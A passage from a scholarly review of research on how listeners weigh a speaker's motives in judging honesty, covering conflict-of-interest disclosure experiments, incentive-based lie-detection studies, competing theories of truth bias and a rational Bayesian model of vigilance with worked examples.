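
The disclosure made estimators more sceptical. On average they took $25,609 off the advice when they knew that the adviser wanted a high estimate, compared with $11,216 when they did not. (These figures differ slightly from the gaps in the table because some advice went to two estimators.) But the advice given with the disclosure was about $65,000 too high, so they removed only about two fifths of the excess. They also earned less than the estimators who did not know about the conflict.

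Listeners discounted the advice too little, and advisers also distorted it more. Cain offers two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. They may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and they may have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied both mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. In real cases, then, the effect of revealing a motive includes how the speaker responds to having it revealed. Experiments like the one with Ms. K. leave this out, because her statement was already written.

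Listeners have difficulty allowing for a motive even when the speaker can't respond. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions after suggesting an answer 50% above or below the true figure. For example, the population of the United States was 281 million at the time, and the suggestions were 422 million and 141 million. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high. Others read that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too low, that it was random, or that its source might have had some unspecified aim. Students' answers shifted towards the suggested numbers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A student who knows that a number is too high still has to decide by how much, and it is easiest to start from that number.

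Sunita Sah later repeated Cain and colleagues' main house-price experiment with small changes for the people receiving the advice. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure, but Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made listeners discount the advice more, estimate higher or judge less accurately. When she combined her results with the original ones, listeners were financially worse off with disclosure. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than how much a disclosed motive changes what listeners believe.

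Other experiments have found that disclosure can help. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and listeners received feedback, and that Church and Kuang found that it helped when listeners could punish bad advice. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could make advice more or less biased. It reminded advisers of the norms of their setting, so its effect depended on whether those norms put clients or self-interest first.

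Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt told advisers that the true value lay within a narrow range, and many still gave figures outside it. Listeners learned from the feedback that these advisers had lied, so a disclosure in the next round confirmed this. In Cain's experiments, the range was wide enough that a bad suggestion could have been an honest error. Cain and Banker think most conflicts of interest in medicine resemble this second case, since a doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely believe in the drug. Cain is defending his own work, but the point is fair. If it is right, knowing a motive helps listeners most when they also have other evidence of a lie. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, add that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers must compete for clients.

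People may also follow advice they no longer trust. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, found that after an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, people worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation. They worried less when someone else disclosed the conflict. A patient who accepts a prescription after such a disclosure may therefore trust the doctor less than before, and an experimenter who records only whether people comply would underestimate how much the motive lowers belief.

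Sometimes a disclosure even raises trust. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers thought better of a blogger's recommendation when the post included a disclosure. The readers seem to have assumed that a sponsored blogger must know the subject. The effect weakened when they thought carefully about the disclosure, much as Campbell and Kirmani's onlookers doubted a salesperson whom busy customers found sincere.

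Field experiments have found that disclosing a possible motive has little effect on decisions. Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, sent patients information about their doctors' financial ties. The patients learned from it, but the researchers concluded that disclosure could not be relied on to make them allow for a doctor's possible bias. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, randomly assigned 838 reviewers at a medical journal to see or not see authors' declared conflicts. Across 1,480 manuscripts, the declarations had no effect on reviewers' ratings of quality. Perhaps the reviewers could not tell how far a particular payment had influenced a particular study. They also had the whole manuscript to judge by, and in the accusation study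 a known motive made little difference to people who read the fullest account.

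## Do people rely on motive more than on behaviour?

The readers of Ms. K.'s accusation could not see or hear her. Observers in Levine's cheating experiments could see the speaker but had to infer a motive from the confession or denial itself. Neither method allows a direct comparison between a known motive and behaviour. Bond and colleagues made this comparison by creating an incentive that predicted lying perfectly, then showing some judges the incentive, some the speaker and some both.

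### An incentive that predicted every lie

Bond and colleagues recruited 32 pairs of students. One student in each pair, the speaker, named a favourite and a least favourite high school course, then watched a clock for 15 minutes, a task that students in a pilot test had found boring. The other student, the instructor, spent most of that time rehearsing a set of instructions. On camera, the instructor then told the speaker which of the two courses to describe and said the speaker could claim either to like it or to dislike it. A speaker who made the claim that was better for the experiment could leave straight afterwards with full credit, while a speaker who made the other claim would have to watch the clock for another 15 minutes.

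Sixteen of the speakers could leave only if they lied. A student describing her favourite course, for example, had to say she disliked it. The other 16 could leave if they told the truth. All 32 made the claim that let them leave, so anyone who knew each speaker's incentive could have predicted every lie.

In three experiments, other students then judged whether the speakers had lied.

| Experiment | What the judges saw or heard | Accuracy |
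|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incentive, then the speaker with sound | 99.08% |
| 2 | Speaker with sound | 58.37% |
| 2 | Incentive | 97.28% |
| 3 | Speaker without sound | 50.61% |
| 3 | Incentive | 97.44% |
| 3 | Incentive, then the speaker without sound | 76.45% |

In the first experiment, 61 judges watched each speaker receive the instructions and then describe the course. They made nine mistakes in 976 judgments. The speakers might have been unusually bad liars, so the second experiment separated the instructions from the speakers' behaviour. Its 62 judges watched instructors and speakers from different pairs. When they judged speakers whose instructions they had not heard, they were right 58% of the time, a little above the usual 54%, and recognised only 52% of the lies. When they heard only the instructions and judged whether the speaker who received them had lied, they were right 97% of the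 time. The most accurate of the 292 groups in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, which all judged from behaviour, was right 73% of the time.

The instructions in the first experiment, however, told judges whether the speaker was about to describe a favourite or least favourite course, as well as what incentive the speaker had. A judge who then heard the speaker complain about a favourite course could recognise the lie from the contradiction alone. In Levine's terms, this is correspondence between a statement and known facts. Judges who heard only the instructions had no statement to compare with the facts, so they had to predict from the incentive what the speaker would say. Their 97% is therefore the better measure of how well people reason from an incentive, at least one this strong, though most real incentives sway only some of the people who face them.

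### When judges could also see the speaker

The third experiment had 121 judges in two groups of about 60. One group judged incentives and speakers separately, as in the second experiment, but with silent videos of the speakers. The other group saw and heard each speaker's instructions and then watched a silent video of the same speaker describing the course.

The second group scored 76%, well below the 97% or so expected if people always put motive first and ignored the video. Judges who had only the silent video did no better than chance, yet adding it to nearly perfect information about motive lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, compare the pull of behaviour in this experiment to that of a magnet.

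Judges who knew the incentive and also watched the video still relied on the incentive. They decided that 82% of the speakers with an incentive to lie were lying, compared with 29% of those with an incentive to tell the truth, a difference of 53 percentage points. Among judges who knew only the incentive, the difference was 95 points, so the video reduced the influence of the incentive by a little under half.

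A judge who followed the incentive 55% of the time and the video 45% of the time would be expected to score the same:

0.55 × 97.44% + 0.45 × 50.61% = 76.4%

The group average can't show whether most judges combined the incentive and the video in this way or whether some relied only on the incentive and others only on the video. Either way, the result counts against the claim that people go by a speaker's motive whenever they know it and turn to behaviour only when they don't, but it doesn't show that behaviour outweighs motive.

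### Why did a useless video lower accuracy?

Bond and colleagues think people find behavioural signs of lying so appealing that they rely on them even when they have better evidence. They also considered several other explanations.

The judges doubted 29% of the truth-tellers and believed 18% of the liars. If they thought their fellow students were too principled to lie just to escape a boring task, most of their mistakes should have been believing liars.

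The judges may also have given more weight to the video because they saw it last, which psychologists call a recency effect. Bond and colleagues reject this because the judges' response to a speaker's behaviour depended on which instructions had come before it. That rules out the possibility that the judges considered only the video, but the video could still have counted for more because it came last. Reversing the order would have tested this directly, but the researchers always showed the incentive first.

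A third possibility is the dilution effect, in which useless information makes people's predictions less extreme even though they still have the useful information. A judge who feels almost certain of a lie after hearing the instructions may feel less certain after watching an ordinary student talk, and may sometimes change the verdict. Bond and colleagues object that people who show the dilution effect usually recognise that the extra information is irrelevant, whereas most people consider behaviour essential for spotting lies. They also point out that judges in the first experiment watched the speaker after learning the incentive, and their accuracy did not suffer.

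The second objection is weak. Judges in the first experiment could hear what the speakers said about the courses, and anyone who remembered the instructions could tell from this whether a speaker was lying. One would expect little dilution of evidence that strong.

The direction of the errors partly supports the researchers' own explanation. Judges said "lie" about 50% of the time when they had only the incentive and 52% of the time when they had only the silent video. A simple blend of the two should fall between these figures, but judges who had both said "lie" 56% of the time. Perhaps they were looking for signs of deception and found them in honest speakers. But the excess is only about four points and doesn't account for most of the lost accuracy. To test whether behaviour has a special appeal, researchers could pair the incentive with a fact that nobody associates with lying, such as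 the speaker's home town. If accuracy fell just as far, dilution would be the better explanation.

The judges may also have had a sensible reason to watch the video. They knew what each speaker stood to gain but could not hear whether the speaker had given in to the incentive, and Bond and colleagues do not report telling them that every speaker had. The judges might reasonably have doubted that a particular student would lie to avoid 15 minutes of boredom, and looked at the student to find out. Their mistake would then have been to expect a silent video to show them.

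### How people say they discover lies

When researchers ask how to spot a liar, people mostly describe behaviour. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) lists the signs people commonly mention, including averted eyes, smiling, blinking and restless movement, none of which distinguishes liars from truth-tellers.

People give different answers when asked about lies they have actually discovered. Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked students to recall one and explain how they had found out. Only 2.4% mentioned the liar's words or manner at the time as their sole source, and 11.3% mentioned them either alone or with something else. Most had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence, a confession or a conflict with something they already knew. Sánchez and colleagues report that across four studies of this kind, 82% of the indicators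 people mentioned were non-behavioural and 17% were behavioural.

In one study, however, people mostly mentioned behaviour when explaining how they had detected lies. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do*, asked 70 students how lies can be detected and then how they had detected lies themselves. Those who described a specific lie mentioned an average of 4.8 behavioural cues in their first answer and 3.1 in their second, while mentions of other kinds of information rose from 0.3 to 1.8. Writing about their general beliefs first may have kept behaviour in the students' minds. But an earlier study of police officers and other adults used the same procedure, and its participants mostly mentioned non-behavioural information when they described real lies.

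Behaviour seems to play a larger part in suspecting a lie than in discovering one. In *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies*, Novotny, Carr and Frank (2018) proposed that behaviour often makes people suspicious and that they then look for evidence. They asked one group of students how they had discovered a lie and another how they had come to suspect one. Behaviour was the main answer for 1.3% of the first group and 43.4% of the second. The wording may have exaggerated this difference, because the researchers asked for "clues" in the question about suspicion and "events" in the one about discovery. When they varied these words separately in a second study, behaviour made up 14% of the answers about discovery and 38% of those about suspicion.

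Even in the second study, most reasons for suspicion had nothing to do with behaviour. Masip and Sánchez (2019) re-examined the data in *How People Really Suspect Lies* and concluded that behaviour was not the main trigger of suspicion, although it mattered more in suspecting lies than in discovering them.

All of these studies relied on people remembering past lies, sometimes long afterwards. Sánchez and colleagues instead asked students to fill in an online survey each time they thought they had caught someone lying. In ten weeks, 25 students reported 67 lies, or about one lie per student every four weeks. The students discovered 41 of these lies (61%) without having been suspicious beforehand, usually through physical evidence, a remark from someone else or a conflict with what they knew.

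In the remaining 26 cases, the students first became suspicious and then tried to find out more. About a third of the methods they used involved behaviour, such as watching the speaker for signs of nervousness. But of the 19 methods they called most useful, 14 involved other information and only 4 involved behaviour. These numbers are small, and nobody verified that the supposed lies were lies.

These surveys show little about motive because the researchers didn't include it among their categories, which were things like evidence, confessions and information from third parties. If a student became suspicious because a friend owed him money, his answer would have been put in another category. The surveys therefore can't test the projected motive model, which is about how suspicion begins. They do show that many people discover lies without having suspected anything, so a motive can't have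 made those people suspicious.

People may also consider motive first and then behaviour. A buyer who learns about a seller's commission may become suspicious and start watching the seller's face. Stel and colleagues had students watch videos with their eyes narrowed to induce distrust or wide open to induce trust. They found that distrust made students worse at recognising honest speakers, partly because distrustful students relied more on false beliefs about behavioural cues. Levine disputed their claims about distrust. Narrowing one's eyes is also an unusual way to become distrustful, and it differs from learning of a motive. But if learning of a motive has a similar effect, a listener who starts with the speaker's incentive could still end up judging by behaviour.

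### What people use when they cannot see the speaker

Zheng, Rozenkrantz and Sharot (2024), in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, studied which cues people use to judge honesty when they have no face or voice to judge, as is often the case online. In their card game, two players see the same seven cards, some red and some blue. A computer picks a card at random for each player, and each reports the colour of their own card. A player who reports blue when the other reports red wins a point, and the other loses one. If both report the same colour, neither wins.

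Players can gain by reporting a red card as blue, but not by reporting a blue card as red. After each round, participants rated the other player's honesty. The other player's reports came from people who had played earlier, so the researchers knew which were lies.

Zheng and colleagues ran three experiments, with 102, 108 and 100 participants. About a quarter of the reports that participants judged were lies in the first and third experiments, and half were lies in the second. The researchers estimated how closely suspicion followed four pieces of information:

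- whether the participant had lied in the same round
- whether the participant had lost the round
- how surprising the reported colour was, given the seven cards
- how surprising it was, counted as positive for blue and negative for red

For example, with three blue cards and four red ones, the chance of drawing blue is 3/7. A report of blue has a surprise value of 4/7, or 0.57, on both the third and fourth measures. A report of red has a value of 0.43 on the third measure. Its value on the fourth is negative, −0.43, because reporting red does not benefit the player who does it.

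The researchers then fitted a statistical model that used the same information to predict which reports were actually lies. For each piece of information, the table shows its weight in people's suspicion, then its weight in the model.

| Information | Experiment 1 (people / model) | Experiment 2 (people / model) | Experiment 3 (people / model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise, signed by who benefits | 0.354 / 0.295 | 0.345 / 0.329 | 0.310 / 0.305 |
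| Surprise alone | 0.197 / 0.313 | 0.186 / 0.351 | 0.194 / 0.336 |
| Participant lost | 0.053 / 0 | 0.050 / 0 | 0.087 / 0.025 |
| Participant lied in the same round | 0.043 / 0 | 0.090 / 0 | 0.079 / 0 |

Zheng and colleagues treat losing as the cue related to motive, since a participant who loses can see that the other player has gained. On that measure, motive had little influence. But the most heavily weighted piece of information combines motive with probability, because it also takes into account who benefits from the report, so the results can't show how much motive matters by itself.

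The game illustrates why a listener needs to consider both the incentive and the mix of cards. If players with a red card report blue 40% of the time, about 71% of blue reports will be lies when one of the seven cards is blue, but only about 6% when six are. The reward for reporting blue is the same in both cases. A participant can use the incentive to identify which reports could be profitable lies, and the mix of cards to judge how likely such a lie is.

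In the first experiment, participants recognised 44% of the lies and wrongly suspected about 20% of the honest reports. The researchers compared them with the model using d′, which measures how well someone separates lies from truths regardless of any general tendency to believe or doubt. A score of 0 means no ability to tell them apart. Participants averaged 0.94, 0.83 and 0.77 in the three experiments, and the model scored 1.44, 1.56 and 1.70. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the researchers fitted it to the correct answers, whereas participants never found out whether they were right.

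According to Zheng and colleagues, people scored lower partly because they used their own lies as a guide to other people's. Participants were more suspicious in rounds where they had lied themselves, and those who lied more often were more suspicious overall. However, participants who relied more on their own lies were not measurably worse at detecting other people's. Better judges differed more clearly in how much attention they paid to how surprising a report was, which people in general gave too little weight.

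The third experiment also tested whether larger incentives make people more suspicious. Participants played one block of rounds for £5 a point and another for £0.01. When the stakes were high, they lied more and were more suspicious of the other players, even though those players were no more dishonest. The researchers had told participants only about their own stakes, so anyone who assumed that the other players also had £5 to gain was projecting onto them a motive they did not have.

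The effect was small, at 0.026 on a suspicion scale from 0 to 1, even though the prize was 500 times larger. Participants' own increase in lying could explain about 15% of the effect. Zheng and colleagues emphasise this part, but the rest may fit the projected motive model more closely, since participants could have imagined the other players' incentives without lying themselves.

### What would make people more accurate?

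People talk about behaviour when they explain how to catch a liar, but they can reason well from incentives and probabilities when those are all they have. However, they don't reliably give the best information the most weight. According to Bond and colleagues, Schul and others (2007) told judges that no more than a third of a series of events would be deceptive and gave them evidence that this was true. The judges would have been right at least 67% of the time if they had called everything honest. Instead, they tried to pick out individual lies and were right less than 60% of the time.

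In *Content in context improves deception detection accuracy*, Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010) gave some judges background information, such as what people normally do in a given situation or a preliminary police report on the crime that a suspect was denying. Sánchez and colleagues report that, across eight experiments, judges with this information were right 75% of the time, compared with 57% for judges who had only the speaker's behaviour.

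Most of this background was information for checking a statement, rather than a reason the speaker might have to lie. The gain therefore doesn't show that learning a speaker's motive would help as much, since honest and dishonest speakers often have the same motive.

In the first of the eight experiments, knowing what was normal in the situation did not make judges more accurate. Such information did help judges in a later experiment, but only after the researchers had motivated them to do well, pointed the information out and explained what it meant.

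Bond and colleagues advise professionals to give a suspect's incentives more weight and the suspect's behaviour less. The evidence is stronger for giving behaviour less weight. Their silent videos made people worse at judging honesty, and students who kept a record of lies for ten weeks seldom found behaviour the most useful guide. Giving incentives more weight helps if they separate liars from honest speakers, as the clock did. For a car buyer, the seller's commission is a good reason to ask for the service record, but watching the seller's face is unlikely to help.

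## Is belief a default, or do listeners weigh motives all the time?

A car buyer learns that the seller works on commission and asks for the car's service record. The buyer may have believed everything the seller said until then, or may have allowed for the seller's interests from the start and allowed for them more after learning about the commission. The buyer would ask for the record in either case, so the request doesn't show whether belief is the default or listeners weigh motives all the time.

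### Three accounts of the listener

In truth-default theory, listeners believe passively until something triggers suspicion, such as an apparent motive to deceive. Levine (2014) accepts that they will miss some lies, but he thinks they lose less this way than by trying to detect every lie as it happens.

The psychologist Chris Street denies that belief is a default. In his adaptive lie detector account, set out in *ALIED* (Street, 2015), people make the best guess they can from the information they have. Some of that information is "individuating", meaning it concerns one particular statement, such as how much detail it contains. Other information is "context-general" and applies to many statements, such as the belief that most people are honest or that salespeople often lie. Street argues that listeners rely more on context when the individuating information is less diagnostic. Behavioural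 cues are weak and most people tell the truth most of the time, so the sensible guess is usually "true", which produces a truth bias. In a setting full of liars, the same reasoning should produce a lie bias.

Information about a motive can be individuating or context-general. Street treats the incentives in Bond and colleagues' clock experiment as individuating, because each speaker's instructions concerned a single statement. A buyer's belief that salespeople lie is context-general, even if it comes from knowing about commissions. On Street's account, that belief should matter less once the buyer finds an invoice for crash repairs.

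Street acknowledges that he has no rule for how people combine two pieces of individuating information, so his account makes no prediction about judges who knew the speaker's incentive and also watched a silent video. He argues that they were not misguided to use the video, since they were still right almost 80% of the time. This defence is weak because judges did far better without the video.

In 2010, Dan Sperber and colleagues argued that people have a set of mental mechanisms, which they called epistemic vigilance, that guard against misinformation from others. These mechanisms assess whether a speaker is competent and why the speaker is communicating. The part concerned with motives is called motivational vigilance. Listeners who use it adjust how much they learn from a speaker based on the speaker's incentives and on the speaker's benevolence, meaning how much weight the speaker gives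 to the listener's interests relative to their own.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian examines an evolutionary argument for vigilance by Sperber and colleagues, who say that listeners need it because speakers have incentives to be dishonest. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them freely, and listening might eventually do more harm than good. But this shows only that listeners need some protection. A mechanism that did nothing until a motive became obvious would also protect them, as would punishing liars discovered weeks later. Michaelian also treats the effectiveness of vigilance against dishonesty as a separate question, and the 54% accuracy of judges in deception experiments is a good reason to ask it.

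| Account | Before anything arouses doubt | Effect of a visible motive to deceive | Why people believe most statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | The listener doesn't consider deception | It can trigger suspicion | Triggers are uncommon |
| Adaptive lie detector account | The listener guesses from context | It changes the guess, depending on how diagnostic it seems | Most people are honest in most settings |
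| Epistemic vigilance | The listener monitors competence and motives | It reduces how much the listener learns | Most speakers seem competent and well-meaning |

### Where the predictions agree and part

Levine and Street both expect people to believe most of what they hear, and both consider this useful, but they disagree about how people decide. Street holds that people weigh information in the same way whether they conclude that a statement is true or a lie. Levine holds that listeners can believe a statement by default, without weighing anything, and that they need a trigger to judge it a lie.

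If so, doubting someone might take more effort than believing them. Street tests this idea against published experiments, though he isn't certain that Levine's theory implies it. In some, people who expected lies judged statements to be lies as quickly as others judged them true. In another, Millar and Millar (1997) made people suspicious and gave some of them a demanding mental task. If disbelief needed extra effort, those given the task should have believed more statements than the others. Instead, they made 7.4% more lie judgments, though the difference was not statistically significant.

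These results count most heavily against the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's older view that people cannot help believing a statement at first and can only reject it afterwards. Levine makes no such claim. In his terms, Millar and Millar's participants had left the truth-default before the task could affect them, because they were already suspicious. Campbell and Kirmani's customers overlooked a salesperson's motive when it was hard to notice, which suggests that being busy may keep people from noticing a reason to doubt, but not from doubting once they notice one.

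The theories seem to part more clearly over places where most people lie. In the Park–Levine model, accuracy rises with the share of honest statements. Street predicts the opposite when listeners expect lies and have no good individuating information. Someone who leaned as far towards disbelief as the average judge leans towards belief would be right about 47% of truths and 61% of lies, and if only 10% of statements were honest would score:

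0.1 × 47% + 0.9 × 61% = 59.6%

The average judge would score 48.4% in the same setting.

In an experiment by Street (2015), participants first learned how reliable four cues were, with the cues accompanying truthful statements between 20% and 80% of the time. They were then told either that most speakers would lie or that most would tell the truth. When the cues were uninformative, participants leaned towards the judgement this information favoured, even when that judgement was "lie", which a fixed tendency to believe could not explain. As the cues became more diagnostic, the information about speakers had less influence or none.

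However, Levine would call a warning that most speakers will lie a trigger, so his theory can explain the result too. Street objects that because the list of triggers is open-ended, Levine's supporters can call anything that leads to disbelief a trigger after the fact, which makes the theory better at describing results than at predicting them. The objection is weaker when the trigger is a motive, because the projected motive model specifies that trigger beforehand. Levine, Kim and Blair could use the model to predict which statements people would doubt.

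Street also relies on a study he did with Daniel Richardson. Raters who had to answer "lie" or "truth" showed a truth bias, but the bias was smaller among raters who could also answer "unsure". Some "truth" answers therefore seem to be guesses by raters who don't know. Street recommends offering the "unsure" option to anyone whose job involves judging honesty, though he accepts that less biased judgments are not necessarily more accurate. The finding doesn't refute Levine, because the raters knew they were judging honesty, and Levine expects some people to remain truth-biased even after they have left the truth-default.

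### A rational model of vigilance

None of these accounts specifies how much a seller's commission should lower a buyer's belief. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, calculate what an ideally rational listener would conclude. They build on the Rational Speech Acts framework, in which listeners interpret words by asking why the speaker chose them. For example, if a listener knows that someone's pet is either a dog or an elephant, a dog owner who wants to be understood will say "my pet barks" rather than "my pet is a mammal", since both animals are mammals. Earlier models of this kind assumed that speakers were either fully cooperative or out to deceive, but Oktar and colleagues also allow for anything in between.

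Their speaker cares about a joint reward:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

The two rewards are what the speaker and the listener each gain if the listener takes a particular action, such as buying a car. The speaker's benevolence is written as λ (lambda). A speaker with λ = 0 considers only their own reward, and one with λ = 1 considers only the listener's.

The speaker chooses what to say according to the joint reward it is likely to bring:

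probability of an utterance ∝ exp(β × expected joint reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp is the exponential function, which turns any number into a positive one and grows quickly as the number increases. The speaker therefore favours utterances with higher expected joint reward, and β (beta) sets how strongly. At β = 0 they choose utterances at random, and at high values they almost always choose the best one. The expected joint reward of an utterance is the sum, over every action open to the listener, of the action's joint reward multiplied by the probability that a trusting listener would take it after hearing the utterance.

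The vigilant listener then works backwards from the statement with Bayes' rule, comparing how likely the speaker would have been to make it if the car were good and if it were bad. A listener who is unsure of the speaker's benevolence or incentive weights each possibility by how probable it seems.

Suppose a car is worth either +2 or −2 to a buyer, with equal odds. The seller can recommend it or say nothing. Silence is worth 0 to both of them, a trusting buyer always follows a recommendation, and β is 1. The seller cares equally about both of them (λ = 0.5) and earns no commission. If the car is good, the joint reward of recommending it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, and the probability that the seller does so is:

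exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)) = 0.73

If the car is bad, the joint reward is −1 and the probability of a recommendation is 0.27. Since good and bad cars are equally common, the probability that a recommended car is good is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27), or 0.73.

Now suppose the seller earns a commission worth 2 on any sale. The joint reward of recommending a good car rises to 2, and that of recommending a bad one rises to 0. The seller now recommends good cars with probability 0.88 and bad ones with probability 0.50, so the buyer's confidence after a recommendation falls to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50), or 0.64. The same calculation for other levels of benevolence gives:

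| Seller's benevolence | Probability that a recommended car is good, no commission | With a commission of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| λ = 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A seller's commission lowers belief in a recommendation because it is another possible reason for making it. Oktar and colleagues call this "explaining away" and compare it to seeing drops of water on a window. Rain is the obvious explanation until one notices the sprinkler is on. A commission doesn't lower belief when the seller is fully benevolent, because that seller would ignore it.

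The probability never falls below 0.50 in this example, however large the commission. A seller who would recommend every car gives the buyer no information about this one, so the buyer is left with the original odds. The same happened to the colleague who heard an ambitious employee praise the boss's plan.

Levine's projected motive model and the rational model make different predictions about a selfish seller who earns no commission. In Levine's model, listeners should believe the recommendation because the seller has no reason to lie. In the rational model, the ideal listener still puts the chance that the car is good at 0.50, because a seller who gains nothing and doesn't care about the buyer is as likely to recommend a bad car as a good one. To be believed in this model, speakers need a motive to help as well as no motive to deceive. The example leaves out motives to help that real strangers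 may have, such as habit and concern for their reputation.

Listeners who disagree about a speaker's benevolence can also draw different conclusions from the same words. A buyer who considers the seller wholly benevolent ends up at 0.88, while one who considers the seller wholly selfish stays at 0.50. Oktar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that political polarisation may persist partly for this reason if each side thinks the other's sources are selfish.

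### Credit cards, houses and prescriptions

Oktar and colleagues tested whether people reason like this by asking 77 adults in the United States to imagine someone recommending a credit card. The recommender was a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner, and received a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. For each combination, participants rated the card from 1 (much worse than other cards) to 7 (much better).

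Ratings fell as the bonus rose and were higher when participants thought the person cared about them. The model's most distinctive prediction is that a bonus should matter less when the person is more benevolent. The results only narrowly supported this (coefficient 0.05, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.09). Participants also rated cards recommended by a stranger below the neutral midpoint, whereas the buyer's estimate in the example never falls below the original odds. Perhaps they suspected that a company willing to pay $1,000 for a new customer was selling a poor card.

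Participants had also rated the card once before they read anything about bonuses. Comparing that rating with the one for no bonus would show whether ruling out an incentive raises belief, but Oktar and colleagues do not report the comparison. Ruling out an incentive did not raise belief in Ms. K.'s accusation.

In 2025 the same three researchers described two larger experiments in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*. In the first, 626 participants judged a credit card, a house recommended by an estate agent or a medicine prescribed by a doctor. Each participant again rated 16 combinations of adviser and incentive. The correlation between the average ratings and the model's predictions was 0.96 for the card, 0.94 for the house and 0.99 for the medicine. For individual participants, the average correlation was 0.60.

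A much simpler rule, which subtracts the incentive from the adviser's perceived benevolence, explained about 32% of the variation in ratings, as did the rational model. Listeners could apply this rule without any theory about how speakers choose their words. A measure of fit that penalises complicated models favoured the rule, but the rational model better predicted how the effect of a larger bonus shrank when the adviser was closer to the participant.

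The second experiment, with 555 participants, separated the simple rule from the rational model by changing who benefits. The card company now split the bonus equally between the adviser and the new customer. Estate agents earned higher commissions on good houses that the owners needed to sell quickly at a steep discount, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success with patients. The simple rule still predicts that a larger incentive will lower belief, while the rational model predicts that it will raise belief. In the car example, if the seller earned the commission of 2 only on good cars, a recommendation would raise the probability of a good car to 0.77, compared with 0.73 with no commission.

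Participants believed advisers more when the incentive was larger. The rational model's correlation with average ratings was 0.96 in all three scenarios, while the simple rule's correlations were −0.59, −0.21 and −0.49. The rule could fit these results if it added the incentive instead of subtracting it, but it would then fail in the first experiment. The researchers acknowledge that people might still rely on several simple rules and choose between them according to the situation.

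This result counts against the idea that people distrust anyone who stands to gain. It is consistent with the projected motive model, because a seller who profits only from good cars has no visible reason to lie about bad ones. However, the researchers explained how the two sides' rewards were connected, corrected participants who misunderstood and explained it again. They also excluded 83 people who failed to grasp the connection. The experiment shows that people can reason well about a shared incentive once they understand it, but many people outside the laboratory may never work it out.

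Speakers can also exploit the inferences listeners draw. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of vigilance in language models, cites the rational model as the best description of how people evaluate advice, but also cites a finding by Fang and colleagues (2026) that listeners are not vigilant towards speakers who do this. For instance, a seller who mentions only last month's inspection may be counting on the buyer to infer that there is nothing worse to report.

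### Advice and spied answers

The credit card experiments asked people to imagine advice. Watson and Morgan (2024), in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, studied what people do with real advice in a two-player online game. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who later adapted the game, describe the task in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* Players have two seconds to look at a picture of blue and yellow circles and work out the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow. Player 1 does this for 20 easy pictures, and Player 2 for 20 harder ones with the same answers.

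After making a guess, Player 2 either sees advice from Player 1 or "spies", as the researchers call it, on the answer Player 1 actually gave. Player 2 can then change the guess. Player 1 can give misleading advice but cannot falsify a spied answer, so if Player 2 pays less attention to advice than to spied answers, distrust is a likely reason.

Watson and Morgan also varied the players' incentives across cooperative, competitive and neutral versions. In the cooperative version, both players earned money if either of them was right. In the competitive version, only the player with more correct answers earned anything. As predicted, when the players were competing, advice was least honest and information from Player 1 had the least influence. When Player 2 could choose, they more often chose to spy.

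Wu and colleagues report that, on average, players moved only slightly less towards advice (34% of the way) than towards a spied answer (37%). At those rates, someone who guessed 2 and then saw the number 12 would change the guess to 5.4 if it was advice and 5.7 if it was a spied answer. Player 2's first guesses were right only 55% of the time, and Player 1 had the easier pictures, so Player 2 would probably have done better by moving further in both cases.

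Psychologists call this reluctance to use other people's information egocentric discounting, and Watson and Morgan asked whether vigilance explains it. Fear of dishonest advice can't explain why players made so little use of spied answers. That fear may explain more of the reluctance between rivals, but on average most of the reluctance seems to have another cause.

To the researchers' surprise, spied answers had more influence than advice only when players could not choose what they saw. When players could choose, advice had more influence, whatever the payoffs. Players who chose advice may already have been inclined to trust it.

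Watson and Morgan inferred trust from changes in players' guesses, a measure closer to everyday listening than a verdict of "lie" or "truth". But the rules of the competitive game made a rival's incentive to mislead obvious, so Levine could say that the rules triggered suspicion before anyone gave advice. Three sets of payoffs are also too few to show whether trust falls gradually as an incentive grows or drops suddenly at some point.

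### How to test for a threshold

If a motive works as a trigger, an incentive should make no difference to a listener until it is large enough to arouse suspicion. If listeners weigh motives all the time, each increase should lower belief a little. The car example, with λ = 0.5, shows what gradual weighing would look like:

| Seller's commission | Probability that a recommended car is good |
|---|---|
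| 0 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.51 |

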